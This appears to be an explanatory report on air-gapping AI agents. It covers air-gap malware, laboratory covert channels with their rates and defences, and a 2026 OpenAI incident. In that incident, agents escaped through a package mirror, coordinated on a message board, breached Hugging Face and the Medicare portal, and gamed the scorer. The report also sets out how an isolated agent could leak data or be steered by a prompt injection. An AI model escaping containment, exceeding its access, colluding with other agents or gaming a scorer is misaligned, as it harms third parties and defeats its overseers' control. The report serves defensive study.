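ESET (2021) compared all the known malware families built for air-gapped networks. It counted 17 over 15 years, including four that came to light in the first half of 2020. All 17 attacked Windows computers and used USB drives to carry data across the gap. More than three-quarters relied on malicious shortcut files or on Windows automatically running a program from a drive.

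Microsoft patched more than ten critical flaws in its handling of shortcut files during the decade before the review. Isolated computers often get such patches late, which leaves them vulnerable for longer to malware on the drives their users depend on.

In most of the 17 families, attackers first infected an internet-connected computer at the target organisation, for example by email. They then waited for an employee to carry a drive from that computer to an isolated one. In rarer cases there was no connected computer, and somebody on site had probably prepared and inserted the drive.

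About half of the families could only send information out, so the attackers could not change the malware's instructions once it was inside. The others could also receive commands, but most could carry out only a few, such as stealing files that matched a pattern.

ESET concluded that every family, including Stuxnet, was designed for some form of espionage. This is partly because ESET counted only malware that sent information back across the gap. Its definition would exclude a program that destroyed equipment without reporting back.

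The air gap appears to exclude most attackers. In a later investigation, ESET noted that only advanced espionage groups, typically sponsored by governments, had built malware to cross air gaps, because breaching an isolated network takes far more resources than breaching a connected one. The review can't be used to calculate a success rate, because nobody knows how many isolated networks attackers tried and failed to enter.

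### Getting stolen files out

ProjectSauron, an espionage platform, stayed hidden for about five years before it became public in 2016. Its operators used specially prepared USB drives that looked like approved devices but had several hundred megabytes of hidden storage, according to Graham Cluley's *Project Sauron stands on the shoulders of past state-sponsored malware*. The drives worked even on computers whose security software blocked unknown drives. Researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security company, were not sure exactly how the data transfer worked.

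A hidden space of 300 megabytes would hold many documents but only a small part of a large AI model. Stealing one terabyte of model weights this way would take more than 3,300 trips, although a thief with a larger drive would need fewer.

The attacks by GoldenJackal, a group that no researcher has firmly linked to a country, show how slow it can be to control an isolated computer by drive. ESET detected the group's tools at a South Asian embassy in Belarus in 2019, and found a newer set at a government organisation in the European Union between May 2022 and March 2024. In ESET's reconstruction of the embassy attack, an infected drive had to reach the isolated computer, return with a description of it, go back in with a program for it to run, and come out again with the stolen files. If staff carried the drive across the gap once a week, in alternating directions, the attackers would get their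 first files three weeks after the infection.

Part of that reconstruction is inference, because ESET never traced how GoldenJackal first got in and never saw the component that must have copied files from the isolated computers to the drives.

It is unclear whether some other malware ever breached an isolated network. ESET discovered Ramsay, which collects documents, in a sample uploaded from Japan to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files. Ramsay could attach itself to programs on removable drives, so an employee might have carried it to an isolated machine. But ESET could not determine how Ramsay's operators would have retrieved the documents, according to Schneier on Security's *Ramsay Malware*. ESET knew of very few victims. It thought the malware was probably still in development, although one of its researchers acknowledged that infections on air-gapped machines would be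 hard to see, according to The Hacker News (2020).

Espionage groups have continued to use removable media since ESET's review. Kaspersky (2023) described malware for taking data from air-gapped systems and called such theft a recurrent strategy. In December 2025, the security company Zscaler discovered a campaign by APT37, a group backed by North Korea. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes tools that could use removable drives to carry commands into isolated systems and files out of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea's APT37 Expands Toolkit to Breach Air-Gapped Networks* presents the campaign as an effort to enter isolated systems, but Park does not name any isolated network that the group entered. The bait was a North Korean newspaper article translated into Arabic, which led Park to suggest that the target might be someone interested in North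 Korean views.

### The route that people kept open for work

Most of these attackers crossed the air gap through an existing opening that staff needed for moving files. An engineer visiting Natanz had a reason to bring in a drive or laptop, and so did the person moving data between American military networks in 2008.

An officially approved USB drive can still carry malware. Kaspersky's *A new attack on secure USB drives* (2024) describes a drive that a government body in Southeast Asia developed to move files between computers in sensitive environments. Attackers altered the drive's access software so that it stole files from the protected section and infected other drives of the same type. Kaspersky had found a similar attack the year before. TechRadar's *Dangerous new malware can crack encrypted USB drives* explains that organisations use such drives to transfer data to other machines,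 including air-gapped ones. Neither account confirms that the malware reached an air-gapped machine, but a rule requiring staff to use the approved drive would have helped it spread.

The surest defence is to remove or disable every USB port. ESET (2021) recommends this but concedes that it "may not be acceptable for all organizations". If closing the ports made staging impossible, the organisation in the first section's example would lose the 25 units of work that depended on staging and would need another way to get the agent's finished work out.

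ESET's milder recommendations preserve more of an agent's usefulness. A site can keep ports working only on the few machines that need them, clean every drive before it enters, and stop programs from running directly off a drive. An agent can work under these restrictions if staff first copy its software packages onto an internal mirror.

A site could also keep every drive that enters. Assuming $10 a drive, a thousand deliveries would cost $10,000. Keeping the drives would prevent the return trip that GoldenJackal needed, but malware could still try to add stolen files to whatever carries the agent's work out. The American contractor rules for outgoing discs would help prevent that. Checking a disc's files might miss hidden storage like ProjectSauron's, but attackers would find it hard to tamper in advance with a disc that staff had just unwrapped. None of these measures would have protected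 the centrifuges at Natanz, because Stuxnet could damage them without a return trip.

### BadBIOS, and what nobody has detected

In 2013, the Canadian security researcher Dragos Ruiu reported malware he called BadBIOS. He believed that infected computers were communicating by high-pitched sound, because one of his laptops seemed to keep exchanging data after he removed its wireless hardware and stopped when he disconnected its speaker and microphone. Other specialists examined files he shared and found nothing malicious, and nobody has independently confirmed the infection. Ruiu suspected that the malware first arrived on USB drives, so even in his account, sound only linked computers that were already infected.

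Researchers have sent data by sound, light and radio waves in laboratories, but ESET found no confirmed attack that used such a method. Its review could include only malware that somebody had discovered. Security companies find much of their malware through reports that their products send from customers' computers, and an air-gapped computer sends none. Discovery can also take years. The earliest known sample of the USBStealer family dates from 2005, but researchers did not describe it publicly until 2014. SecurityWeek also notes that most of the families became inactive after exposure, and their operators may have switched to tools that nobody has found yet.

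This blind spot probably makes USB drives look somewhat more dominant than they are. Malware that travels by drive often leaves copies on connected computers, where security products can find it. A signal between two machines in a locked room leaves much less evidence. If the 17 families were a random sample, finding no covert signals among them would still be compatible with a true share of up to about 16%. They are not a random sample, so the share could be higher.

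ESET learned of three of the 17 families from leaked documents about hacking tools, published under the name Vault 7, and never found the malware itself. These three are a useful check on the sample because their inclusion didn't depend on anyone detecting them on a victim's computer. They used USB drives too, but three families from one leak are only modest evidence. Attackers also have a practical reason to prefer drives, which hold a lot of data and which employees already carry across the gap. A covert signal also needs malware on the isolated machine, and a drive is the usual way to put it there.

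The operating system may be a worse blind spot for anyone isolating AI. The known families all attacked Windows, which is common in offices and on engineers' workstations, but large AI models mostly run on Linux servers. The absence of known Linux cases doesn't prove that these servers are safe, because few of the isolated networks that attackers targeted in those 15 years were built to run AI.

### How an agent behind the gap would differ

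None of the investigators above reported an AI model in the malware, so any comparison with an isolated agent is an inference. The main difference is that the attackers had to write the malware in advance for a network they usually could not see. If it failed on the isolated computer, the attackers might not find out for weeks, and about half of the malware families had no way to receive a correction. An isolated agent is already running on the computer with permission to use tools. It can read the local documentation, write a program, see why it failed and try again within seconds.

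An agent that tried to misuse this access would therefore not need the detailed advance knowledge that Stuxnet required. It would also not need an infected drive to get in, so scanning incoming drives would not stop it. The operator would have to check what leaves at least as carefully as what enters.

An outside attacker might also benefit. The attacker could put a prompt injection in a document that staff were likely to carry in, and leave the agent to work out the details of the attack, instead of building malware for an unknown network. If that worked, attacks on isolated networks might no longer require a government's resources. But the attack would fail if the agent recognised the instructions as hostile and ignored them.

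The agent would have disadvantages too. Malware such as GoldenJackal's had a partner program on a connected computer, which collected the stolen files and sent them on. An agent acting alone has no such partner unless somebody takes a program it wrote and runs it on a connected computer, which is a good reason to let its programs out only as reviewed source code. Its operator also knows it is there and can record every command it gives, whereas the embassy in Belarus presumably did not know the malware was there. However quickly the agent adapts, it would still need a person to carry a drive out of the building.

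## Laboratory experiments on signals that leak from isolated computers

A working computer gives off light, sound, heat and radio waves. In laboratories, researchers have used all of these to get data out of isolated computers. Most of these channels are slow and reach only a few metres, but an agent that used one would need neither a network nor a person to carry a drive out of the building. The theory behind these experiments began with a simpler case, in which two programs share one computer.

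### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run someone else's program on confidential data without the data reaching the program's owner. A customer can usually see when a program gives wrong answers, but a leak generally leaves no sign. Some of the leaks Lampson described are obvious, such as the program saving the data in a file its owner can open. More subtly, the program could hide a few bits in the amount on the customer's bill, if the owner gets a copy. It could also affect how fast the whole computer runs, which another program might detect. Lampson called this last kind of channel covert and pointed out that any effect greater than zero, however small, is enough to carry data reliably, though perhaps very slowly.

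Lampson's simplest remedy was total isolation, in which the confined program may not call any other program. He rejected this as "quite impractical" because even routine requests to the operating system can leak data. He preferred to let the customer decide in advance what the program may put into each channel and have the system enforce that decision, for instance by slowing the program down. If this is too burdensome, the customer can accept some leakage and limit its rate. Lampson also allowed that a program might stop working once confined, so his account of the problem already included a loss of usefulness.

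Closing covert channels slows a computer because it limits how programs share hardware. Programs that share a processor and memory can each detect something about what the others are doing. An operator can give each program a fixed portion of memory, but any memory a program isn't using then sits idle. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) describes a stricter arrangement for machines with several processors, in which programs of different classifications never run at the same time. If every waiting program has a different classification, all but one of the processors sit idle.

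Other remedies leave the channel open and add noise to it. One method, which made programs' measurements of time less precise, slowed a VAX, a common computer of the period, by 5% to 6%. Running decoy programs could remove up to about 75% of a typical channel's capacity, but the decoys also use computing time. In 1975, Steven Lipner concluded that closing covert channels seemed to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty", according to lecture slides from Purdue University. The later methods have a smaller penalty partly because they only reduce the leak.

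Even a small slowdown is expensive on AI hardware. If an isolated supercomputer costs $50 million a year, the hypothetical figure used earlier, a 5% slowdown would waste $2.5 million of computing annually. An operator can avoid much of this loss by putting agents on the same machine only if they are all allowed to see the same data, since a leak between them would then reveal nothing new.

### Official limits, and what they allow

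In 1985, the US Defense Department adopted criteria for trusted computers that included *A Guideline on Covert Channels*. The department considered a channel's rate "high" if it exceeded 100 bits per second, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. Rates below 1 bit per second were acceptable in most settings, given how much it might cost to reduce them further. The department also wanted systems to be able to record the use of any channel faster than one bit in ten seconds, so that administrators could detect a serious leak without slowing the system down.

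These limits concern programs that share a computer, so they are only a rough guide to a signal that crosses a room. Gligor also doubted that the same limits could suit every system. In one of his examples, a system that processes 10,000 satellite images has a channel of 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the "high" threshold. A spy could copy at most 18 images an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection, and an audit would very likely detect the leak. In another, a system generates 64-bit encryption keys that stay valid for about eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second, a tenth of the rate the department found acceptable, could leak a key in under 11 minutes. Gligor suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second for that system.

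The same arithmetic applies to an isolated AI agent. The time a leak takes is the number of bits divided by the rate:

| What leaks | Size | At 1 bit per second | At 100 bits per second | At 1,000 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An encryption key | 256 bits | 4 minutes | 3 seconds | A quarter of a second |
| A one-megabyte document | 8 million bits | 93 days | 22 hours | 2 hours |
| A terabyte of model weights | 8 trillion bits | 250,000 years | 2,500 years | 250 years |

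At these rates, an operator worried mainly about stolen weights has far more to fear from someone carrying them out on a drive than from these signals. A stolen key is useful only to someone who also has the data it protects or access to the system it opens. But if the operator stores encrypted backups of the weights off site, a leaked key could expose the weights in minutes, while leaking them directly would take centuries.

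### Radio waves and magnetic fields

Much of the research on physical channels comes from Mordechai Guri's group at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. *A Survey on Air-Gap Attacks* (Park, Yoo and colleagues, 2023) compares sixteen methods, most of them from this group. The idea is older than the group's work. According to *MAGNETO* (2018), Kuhn and Anderson showed in 1998 that an attacker could control the radio emissions from a computer display.

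In *COVID-bit*, Guri (2022) sent data by radio from isolated desktop computers to a phone or laptop at up to 1,000 bits per second and over two metres or more. The usable rate falls with distance, so a receiver at two metres might not get the full 1,000. The results also depended heavily on the computer. Two of the three desktops still gave a clear signal at two metres, while the third's signal had almost faded out at 60 centimetres. A laptop reached 100 bits per second without errors. A Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, worked only at very close range.

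At 1,000 bits per second, between 0.8% and 1.8% of the bits from the three desktops arrived wrong. If the errors were independent, a 256-bit key would have arrived intact between 1% and 13% of the time. At 200 bits per second, Guri measured no errors from the same computers. A key would take 1.3 seconds to send at that rate, and a one-megabyte document would take 11 hours. He estimates that a person types about 20,000 bits in an hour, which would take 100 seconds to send.

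Guri's method needed no administrator rights, and it worked from inside a virtual machine, though the signal was somewhat weaker. He tested only one brand of virtual machine, but the result suggests that an ordinary sandbox might not stop such a signal, because the signal is a side effect of running the program.

Other radio experiments vary widely in speed and range. One sent 480 bits per second to a phone up to seven metres away. Another sent only one or two bits per second to an ordinary mobile phone up to 1.5 metres away. *RAMBO* (2024) describes another radio channel, which transmits from a computer's memory. Published figures for the same experiment sometimes differ. For USBee, an experiment with USB connectors, *LED-it-GO* (2017) lists 4,800 bits per second, while *SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026) lists 160 to 640.

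A metal enclosure, often called a Faraday cage, blocks radio waves but lets through low-frequency magnetic fields, which fade quickly with distance. *MAGNETO* sent data to a phone no more than 12 centimetres away, at up to 5 bits per second. *ODINI*, a related experiment, reached 1.5 metres and sent 256 bits in about six seconds. A shielded room with a few metres of controlled space around the computers should therefore defeat both methods, at least at the reported distances.

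### Sound, light and heat

Computers with speakers can exchange data in sound too high-pitched for people to hear. An experiment called MOSQUITO reached 10 to 166 bits per second, and the survey gives a distance of about eight metres for this type of signal. Many secure sites already ban speakers, a policy known as an "audio gap".

*Fansmitter* (2016) showed that a computer without speakers can still leak data through the noise of its cooling fan. The fan sent 900 bits an hour to a phone up to eight metres away. That is a quarter of the rate the Defense Department found acceptable in 1985, but it is enough to send a 256-bit key in 17 minutes. Hard-disk noise is faster, at 180 bits a minute, but it reaches only two metres, and the method doesn't work with solid-state drives, which have replaced many hard disks. Power-supply noise carried up to 50 bits per second, at distances of up to five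 metres.

Light has produced the highest rate among these experiments, apart from the disputed figure for USBee. *LED-it-GO* reports up to 4,000 bits per second from the light that shows when a hard drive is busy. At that rate, a terabyte of weights would take 63 years to send. Park and colleagues report that the same light takes 10 to 100 seconds to send 256 bits, which is at most 26 bits per second. They don't explain the difference, but they note that speed depends mainly on how well the receiver can read the light. Screens can also leak data, and *VisiSploit* (2016) reports a range of one to eight metres for its method.

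All the optical methods need a clear line of sight, and some are easy to notice. Keyboard lights rarely blink in normal use, so a person in the room might well wonder why they had started. Infrared lights on security cameras are harder to notice because people can't see them. These lights sent 20 bits per second per camera over tens of metres, and a more sensitive receiver might work from much farther away. The cameras could also receive messages. Of the sixteen methods in the survey, only those using cameras, speakers and heat work in both directions.

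Heat is by far the slowest of these signals. *BitWhisper* (2015) passed data between two computers up to 40 centimetres apart at one to eight bits an hour. At that rate, a 256-bit key would take between 32 hours and 11 days, and a page of 3,000 characters at least 125 days.

### Watches, phones and mice

Recent work has added new receivers, such as the smartwatch in *SmartAttack* (2025). People may keep their watches on after handing in their phones, so a rule that bans only phones is out of date.

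Choi, Jung and Yoon published SPECTER in October 2026. They leaked data by controlling a computer's USB power, and tried three ways to receive it: a phone charging from the computer, an accessory that someone could see, and a radio antenna. A phone received 0.2 to 0.25 bits per second, so a 256-bit key would take 17 to 21 minutes. A mouse attached to a Windows laptop reached 1 bit per second.

Choi and colleagues tried five accessories on each of two computers. Three worked on the Windows laptop, but none worked on the desktop running Ubuntu, a version of Linux. The antenna had to touch the USB cable. The method also needs administrator rights, which an operator can withhold from an agent. Someone nearby might notice the transmission, because the mouse sometimes stopped working and some phones lit up. The researchers did not measure error rates systematically, and their transmission rates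 count all the signals sent, including those that carry no useful data.

The table below combines figures from the survey, *LED-it-GO*, and Choi and colleagues' comparison of earlier work. All the methods need malware, or some other program that will leak data, on the isolated computer.

| Type | Reported rate | Reported distance | What else must be in place | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
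| Radio waves | 1 to 1,000 bits per second; one disputed figure of 4,800 | About 1 to 10 metres | A phone, laptop or radio receiver nearby | Shielding and distance |
| Magnetic fields | 5 to 43 bits per second | 12 centimetres to 1.5 metres | A magnetic sensor, such as a phone's | Distance |
| Sound from speakers | 10 to 166 bits per second | About 8 metres | Speakers, and a device that can pick up the sound | Removing speakers |
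| Sound from fans, disks and power supplies | 0.25 to 50 bits per second | 2 to 8 metres | A microphone nearby | Distance, and a ban on phones |
| Fan vibration | 0.5 bits per second | About 2 metres | A motion sensor nearby | Distance, and a ban on phones |
| Light | 5 to 4,000 bits per second | 1 metre to tens of metres | A camera or light sensor with a clear view | Blocking the view |
| Heat | 1 to 8 bits per hour | 40 centimetres | A second infected computer beside the first | Moving computers apart |
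| Current in power lines | 10 to 1,000 bits per second | The length of the power line | A sensor on the building's wiring | Locking up the wiring |
| USB power | 0.2 to 1 bit per second | A cable's length, or line of sight | Administrator rights, and a phone or observer | Banning phones and logging USB events |

### Would any of this work outside a laboratory?

ESET found no confirmed attack that used such a channel, although the signal would be hard to detect afterwards. There are also practical reasons to expect few such attacks. Park and colleagues note that the experiments assume the isolated computers have no wireless connections, malware has already infected one of them, and nothing interferes with the signal on its way to the receiver, which is seldom true in real buildings. They also expect that an attacker trying to stay hidden would often get much less than the published speeds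 and distances, and that a transfer could take anywhere from minutes to days.

An AI agent changes the second assumption, because it is already inside and doesn't need the suppliers, contaminated software or insiders that *Mind The Gap* (2024) lists as ways for malware to get in. It would still need an accomplice, a hidden device or an infected machine nearby to receive the signal, and an accomplice would have to know to listen for it. None of these experiments involved an AI agent, so they don't show whether one could set up such a channel by itself.

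The need for a receiver also makes these channels less attractive to spies. Someone who can stand beside the computer with a phone can often photograph the screen instead. A page of 3,000 characters would take 24 seconds to send at 1,000 bits per second and four minutes at 100, while a photograph takes about a second. A covert signal is more useful to someone who can get near the room but isn't allowed in, as in Guri's example of a visitor with a phone on the other side of a wall.

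The experiments mostly used desktops and laptops, but large AI models run in server halls. A hall full of cooling fans would probably drown out the sound of any one fan. The hall's cooling system would also disturb a heat signal, which already takes more than a day to send a key. Noise protects less against light signals, because a camera with a clear view can pick out one blinking light among thousands.

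Radio leaks are harder to judge. Guri ran other work on his computers during transmission, including video playback and heavy calculation. The signal from his most powerful desktop did not weaken, and the laptop's weakened only a little, so a busy computer doesn't necessarily hide its own signal. But a test on a single desktop doesn't show whether the radio noise from thousands of servers would hide the signal, and *COVID-bit* includes no test in a server hall. An operator could find out for a particular building by running a test program inside and measuring the signal outside the walls.

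### What the defences cost

Distance is the simplest defence, and it takes proportionally less extra space at larger sites. If a room of isolated computers measures 10 metres by 10 and the operator keeps people and other equipment at least 2 metres from its walls on every side, the site needs 14 metres by 14, nearly twice the floor area. With an 8-metre margin, it needs almost seven times the area. For a hall that measures 100 metres by 100, the same two margins add only 8% and 35%. Distance is therefore more practical for a large AI data centre than for a small laboratory in a shared office building.

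Shielding can replace much of that space. Guri calls it costly and impractical on a large scale, though he gives no prices. An operator could shield one room and put only the most sensitive work there. Malware can't tamper with a radio monitor that is separate from the computers, but such a monitor also costs money and raises false alarms. Jamming the signals is illegal or restricted in many countries.

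Other physical measures mostly inconvenience people. Staff have to leave phones and watches outside, so they are harder to reach and can't use a phone to log in to other systems. Without speakers and microphones, they can't make video calls from their desks. A windowless room blocks the view from outside but is a less pleasant place to work. Security cameras need a separate network, since a program that controlled them could use their infrared lights to send signals. None of this hinders the agent, which doesn't need phones or windows to work. Device bans do little against a dishonest employee or a receiver hidden in the equipment.

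Software defences do reduce the agent's usefulness. Guri found that holding a processor at a fixed speed weakened the radio signal, but only a very low speed made a large difference. Going from 4.8 to 1 gigahertz cut the signal's power about a hundredfold and left the processor with roughly a fifth of its speed. The signal was still detectable. A task that depended on the processor would take nearly five times as long. (Large models do most of their computing on specialised chips, which Guri did not test, so the loss for an AI agent could be smaller.)

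He also tried to drown out the signal by running random work on the same processor. Enough random work made the signal almost disappear, but it takes computing time away from the agent, and malware that controlled the whole system could switch it off. Checking programs for suspicious patterns of activity also slows the computer. This would work especially badly with an AI agent, because writing code, running tests and searching documents use the processor irregularly all day, so legitimate work would set off many false alarms. Choi and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, recording when software switches USB devices on and off. This should cause fewer false alarms, since an agent seldom has a reason to switch them.

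The cheapest protection may be to keep short secrets away from the agent. Model weights and large document collections are too big to leak at these speeds, so the main targets are keys and passwords. An operator can store the keys to off-site backups on a separate machine that the agent can't reach, and give the agent only passwords that work inside the air gap, which would be of little use to anyone outside if they leaked. The operator still needs walls and distance to protect short secrets that the agent needs for its work, such as a formula or the name of an informant.

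## OpenAI's test environment and its package server, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents escaped a test environment at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They got out through a package mirror, which OpenAI had kept available to them because some of their work depended on it, so they did not need to use sound, light or stray radio waves. OpenAI has since explained why it kept that connection and described the consequences of the failure in general terms.

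### A server that the agents needed

In OpenAI's research environment, each agent worked in its own container, a restricted space for running programs. An agent could have a command line, a browser and a way to install packages. Separate network rules controlled what it could reach, and according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, these rules varied with the task. The company intended some agents to work without the internet, and gave others access to software packages or a cached copy of the web.

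The packages came from Artifactory, software from JFrog that OpenAI ran on its own machines as a package mirror. OpenAI writes that these controls "balanced security and utility", given how it understood the threat at the time. The mirror also made installation more reliable.

The mirror downloaded packages from the internet, so it had the outside connection that the agents lacked. It also served many agents at once. OpenAI invited researchers from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) point out that Artifactory is not explicitly designed to keep its users' activity separate. The server gave the agents a way to reach the internet and each other, although OpenAI had otherwise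 cut them off from both.

### From a missing file to Hugging Face

The trouble began during ordinary training rather than a cybersecurity test. On 8 May, the agent that couldn't open the Google Drive links for its spreadsheet tried to reach the internet through the mirror and failed. On 12 May, the agent missing its protein file left a note on the server asking other agents for it. Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board that OpenAI had not planned.

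By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the mirror to reach the internet. That day, agents doing unrelated work also used the cached web, which OpenAI had provided for reading pages, to create material on Hugging Face's public site. Around this time, an internal team noticed some of the messages and some of the forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the next incident, in early July, did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

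In late June, agents gained administrator control of the mirror. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert on 27 June, which staff traced to agents using the message board. The staff on call decided the test could continue. Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use made the mirror unavailable. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the flaws it had found, brought a rebuilt version online on 6 July and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents were back on the internet. They went on to exploit more previously unknown flaws in the rebuilt mirror.

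The July test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a software weakness into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that the company had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. In a summary of the full report, Greenblatt (2026) estimates that the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for about 5%.

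Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's server processes, gained administrator-level access to some of its systems and downloaded four private collections of code. The agents were trying to pass the test. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected its data. On 19 July, an alert about unusual account activity led OpenAI's staff to the agents, which gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters the same day. OpenAI began stopping the tests, connected the two incidents on 20 July and announced its involvement on 21 July, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one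 of its models* reports. The announcement came eight weeks after agents first reached the internet through the mirror.

### How isolation contributed

OpenAI later reviewed the training of the models involved and found that they had increasingly learned to probe their surroundings, particularly when expected tools or internet access were missing or broken. If an improvised method worked, the agent received a reward for completing the task, and training strengthened the habit.

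One agent had to publish a post with a particular time on a practice social media site, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent gained full control of the machine, changed the time and received the reward. Because of the missing tool, a routine task taught the agent to get round restrictions.

Isolation can make many tasks impossible at once. Staging could have prevented the two cases in May, but staging every file is difficult at the scale of AI training. If an operator prepared a million tasks and forgot a necessary file in one of every thousand, agents would face 1,000 impossible tasks. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot easily ensure every training problem is solvable in the way it intends.

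#### The 198 unsolved tasks

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and before the incident none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The difference in rates is therefore

(93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a task that some model had solved.

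That ratio does not isolate the effect of impossibility. Agents may have worked longer on unsolved tasks, and OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the board. Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reports that Astra, a newer model, honestly solved some of ExploitGym's hardest tasks.

Wijk and colleagues explain that an ExploitGym task is impossible when the agent cannot attack the program through the weakness it has to use. The test's creators included such tasks unintentionally, because it is hard to tell in advance whether a weakness is usable. An agent with internet access would have faced the same problem, so isolation did not make these tasks impossible either. However, that agent could have started looking for answers online immediately.

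The May tasks are therefore better evidence than the July ones that isolation itself can lead an agent to look for a way out. Neither case shows that connected agents would have behaved better overall. OpenAI has not published a comparison of the same agents on the same tasks with and without internet access.

#### An attack that could not raise the score

Wijk and colleagues conclude that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents with impossible tasks usually started the search for ways to cheat. They seem to have wanted mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked and, to a lesser extent, to steal answers.

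OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that most of the agents had already obtained a correct answer by cheating. They mistakenly believed that the scorer would also check how they had found it, so they kept going for days even though their scores could not improve.

An agent with a good reason to report that its task was impossible might have stopped much earlier. OpenAI is now expanding training that rewards agents for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Such training matters even more behind an air gap, where agents will meet more tasks they cannot finish. Operators need agents to hand those tasks back, and should not count every unfinished task as the agent's failure.

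### The Medicare breach

An earlier incident in Australia showed that giving agents internet access does not remove the problem. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. When that failed, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from documents the government gave to parliament.

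OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs, but the company did not notify the agency responsible until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* that Australia's prime minister called the situation "obviously unacceptable". In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the response.

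This agent was already online, so it had no need to escape. It lacked permission to see certain data and tried to get around that restriction, much as the isolated agents had tried to get around theirs. An air gap would have kept it from reaching the portal, but also from consulting the public websites that made the research possible.

### What the response cost OpenAI

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research environment and at first blocked all outbound network access there. It also paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed each type of work before allowing it to resume.

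For two weeks, the company also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It moved staff to security, safety and alignment work, and put its largest planned training run on hold. The run restarted on 28 August, but some smaller experiments were still paused on 1 September. OpenAI describes "significant cost and delays to frontier research" without giving a figure.

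OpenAI had other reasons for these measures besides the incident. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026), which also reports that the company had never before paused AI development over safety. OpenAI had separately concluded that Astra, which was not involved in the incident, might be capable of serious cyberattacks. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the delay. Astra came out on 3 September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), so the delay probably made customers wait weeks rather than months longer.

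A two-week pause is 3.8% of a year. Stricter isolation that made the paused research 1% less productive all year would have saved research time overall if it reduced the yearly chance of such a pause by more than about 26 percentage points. If it made the research 10% less productive, it would have lost more time than it saved, even if it prevented one such pause every year. Both estimates leave out the longer delay to the largest run, the staff time and the harm to Hugging Face, all of which strengthen the case for stricter isolation.

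Some of the lost usefulness is permanent. OpenAI now runs automated monitors that examine agents' actions and written reasoning, and it estimates that they use about 20% as much computing as the work they monitor. An operator with a fixed supply of computing would therefore have to cut agent work by about 17% to run the same monitoring. The overhead varies considerably between tasks.

### The new access rules

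OpenAI's new rules are strictest for high-risk work and for code that it does not trust:

| | High-risk or untrusted work | Other research work |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | None, either directly or through another service | Approved destinations only |
| Cached web | Only where a specific workflow needs it | Case by case, sometimes including live pages |
| Isolation | A virtual machine and two separate layers of network controls | A higher standard of protection than before |

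The two layers of network controls are meant to prevent any single flaw from letting an agent out. Suppose each layer has a one-in-ten chance of containing a flaw that agents can find. If the layers are independent, the chance that both have one is one in a hundred. If both depend on the same software, a flaw in it could make both fail, so the chance could be one in ten. OpenAI therefore wants controls that do not rely on each other, and it is isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that agents can still reach.

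High-risk agents lose the live web under these rules, which would matter most for BrowseComp-style research. Other projects can stay more useful, but someone has to review each request for live pages. OpenAI gives no figures for how long these reviews take.

Much depends on what counts as high-risk. The first messages came from agents working on a protein problem, which few people would have expected to lead to a cyberattack. OpenAI partly addresses this by classifying models as well as tasks. Its strictest safeguards cover all work involving Astra or its specialised cyber models, whatever the subject, and all other cyber-related tasks.

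The research machines are still not air-gapped. The cached web is a shared service, like the mirror, and agents had already misused an earlier version of it in May.

### Sandbox, model or monitoring?

The case against the sandbox is that OpenAI let agents share a server that had an internet connection, and resumed testing soon after discovering that agents had taken control of that server. OpenAI concedes in its report that blocking direct internet access was not enough.

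OpenAI could have loaded a fixed set of packages into each container and removed the mirror. Agents would then have had no shared package server to misuse, but they would have had to stop or improvise whenever they needed a package nobody had predicted. The mirror was there to prevent this loss of usefulness, which would probably have been small for a cybersecurity test with a known list of tasks.

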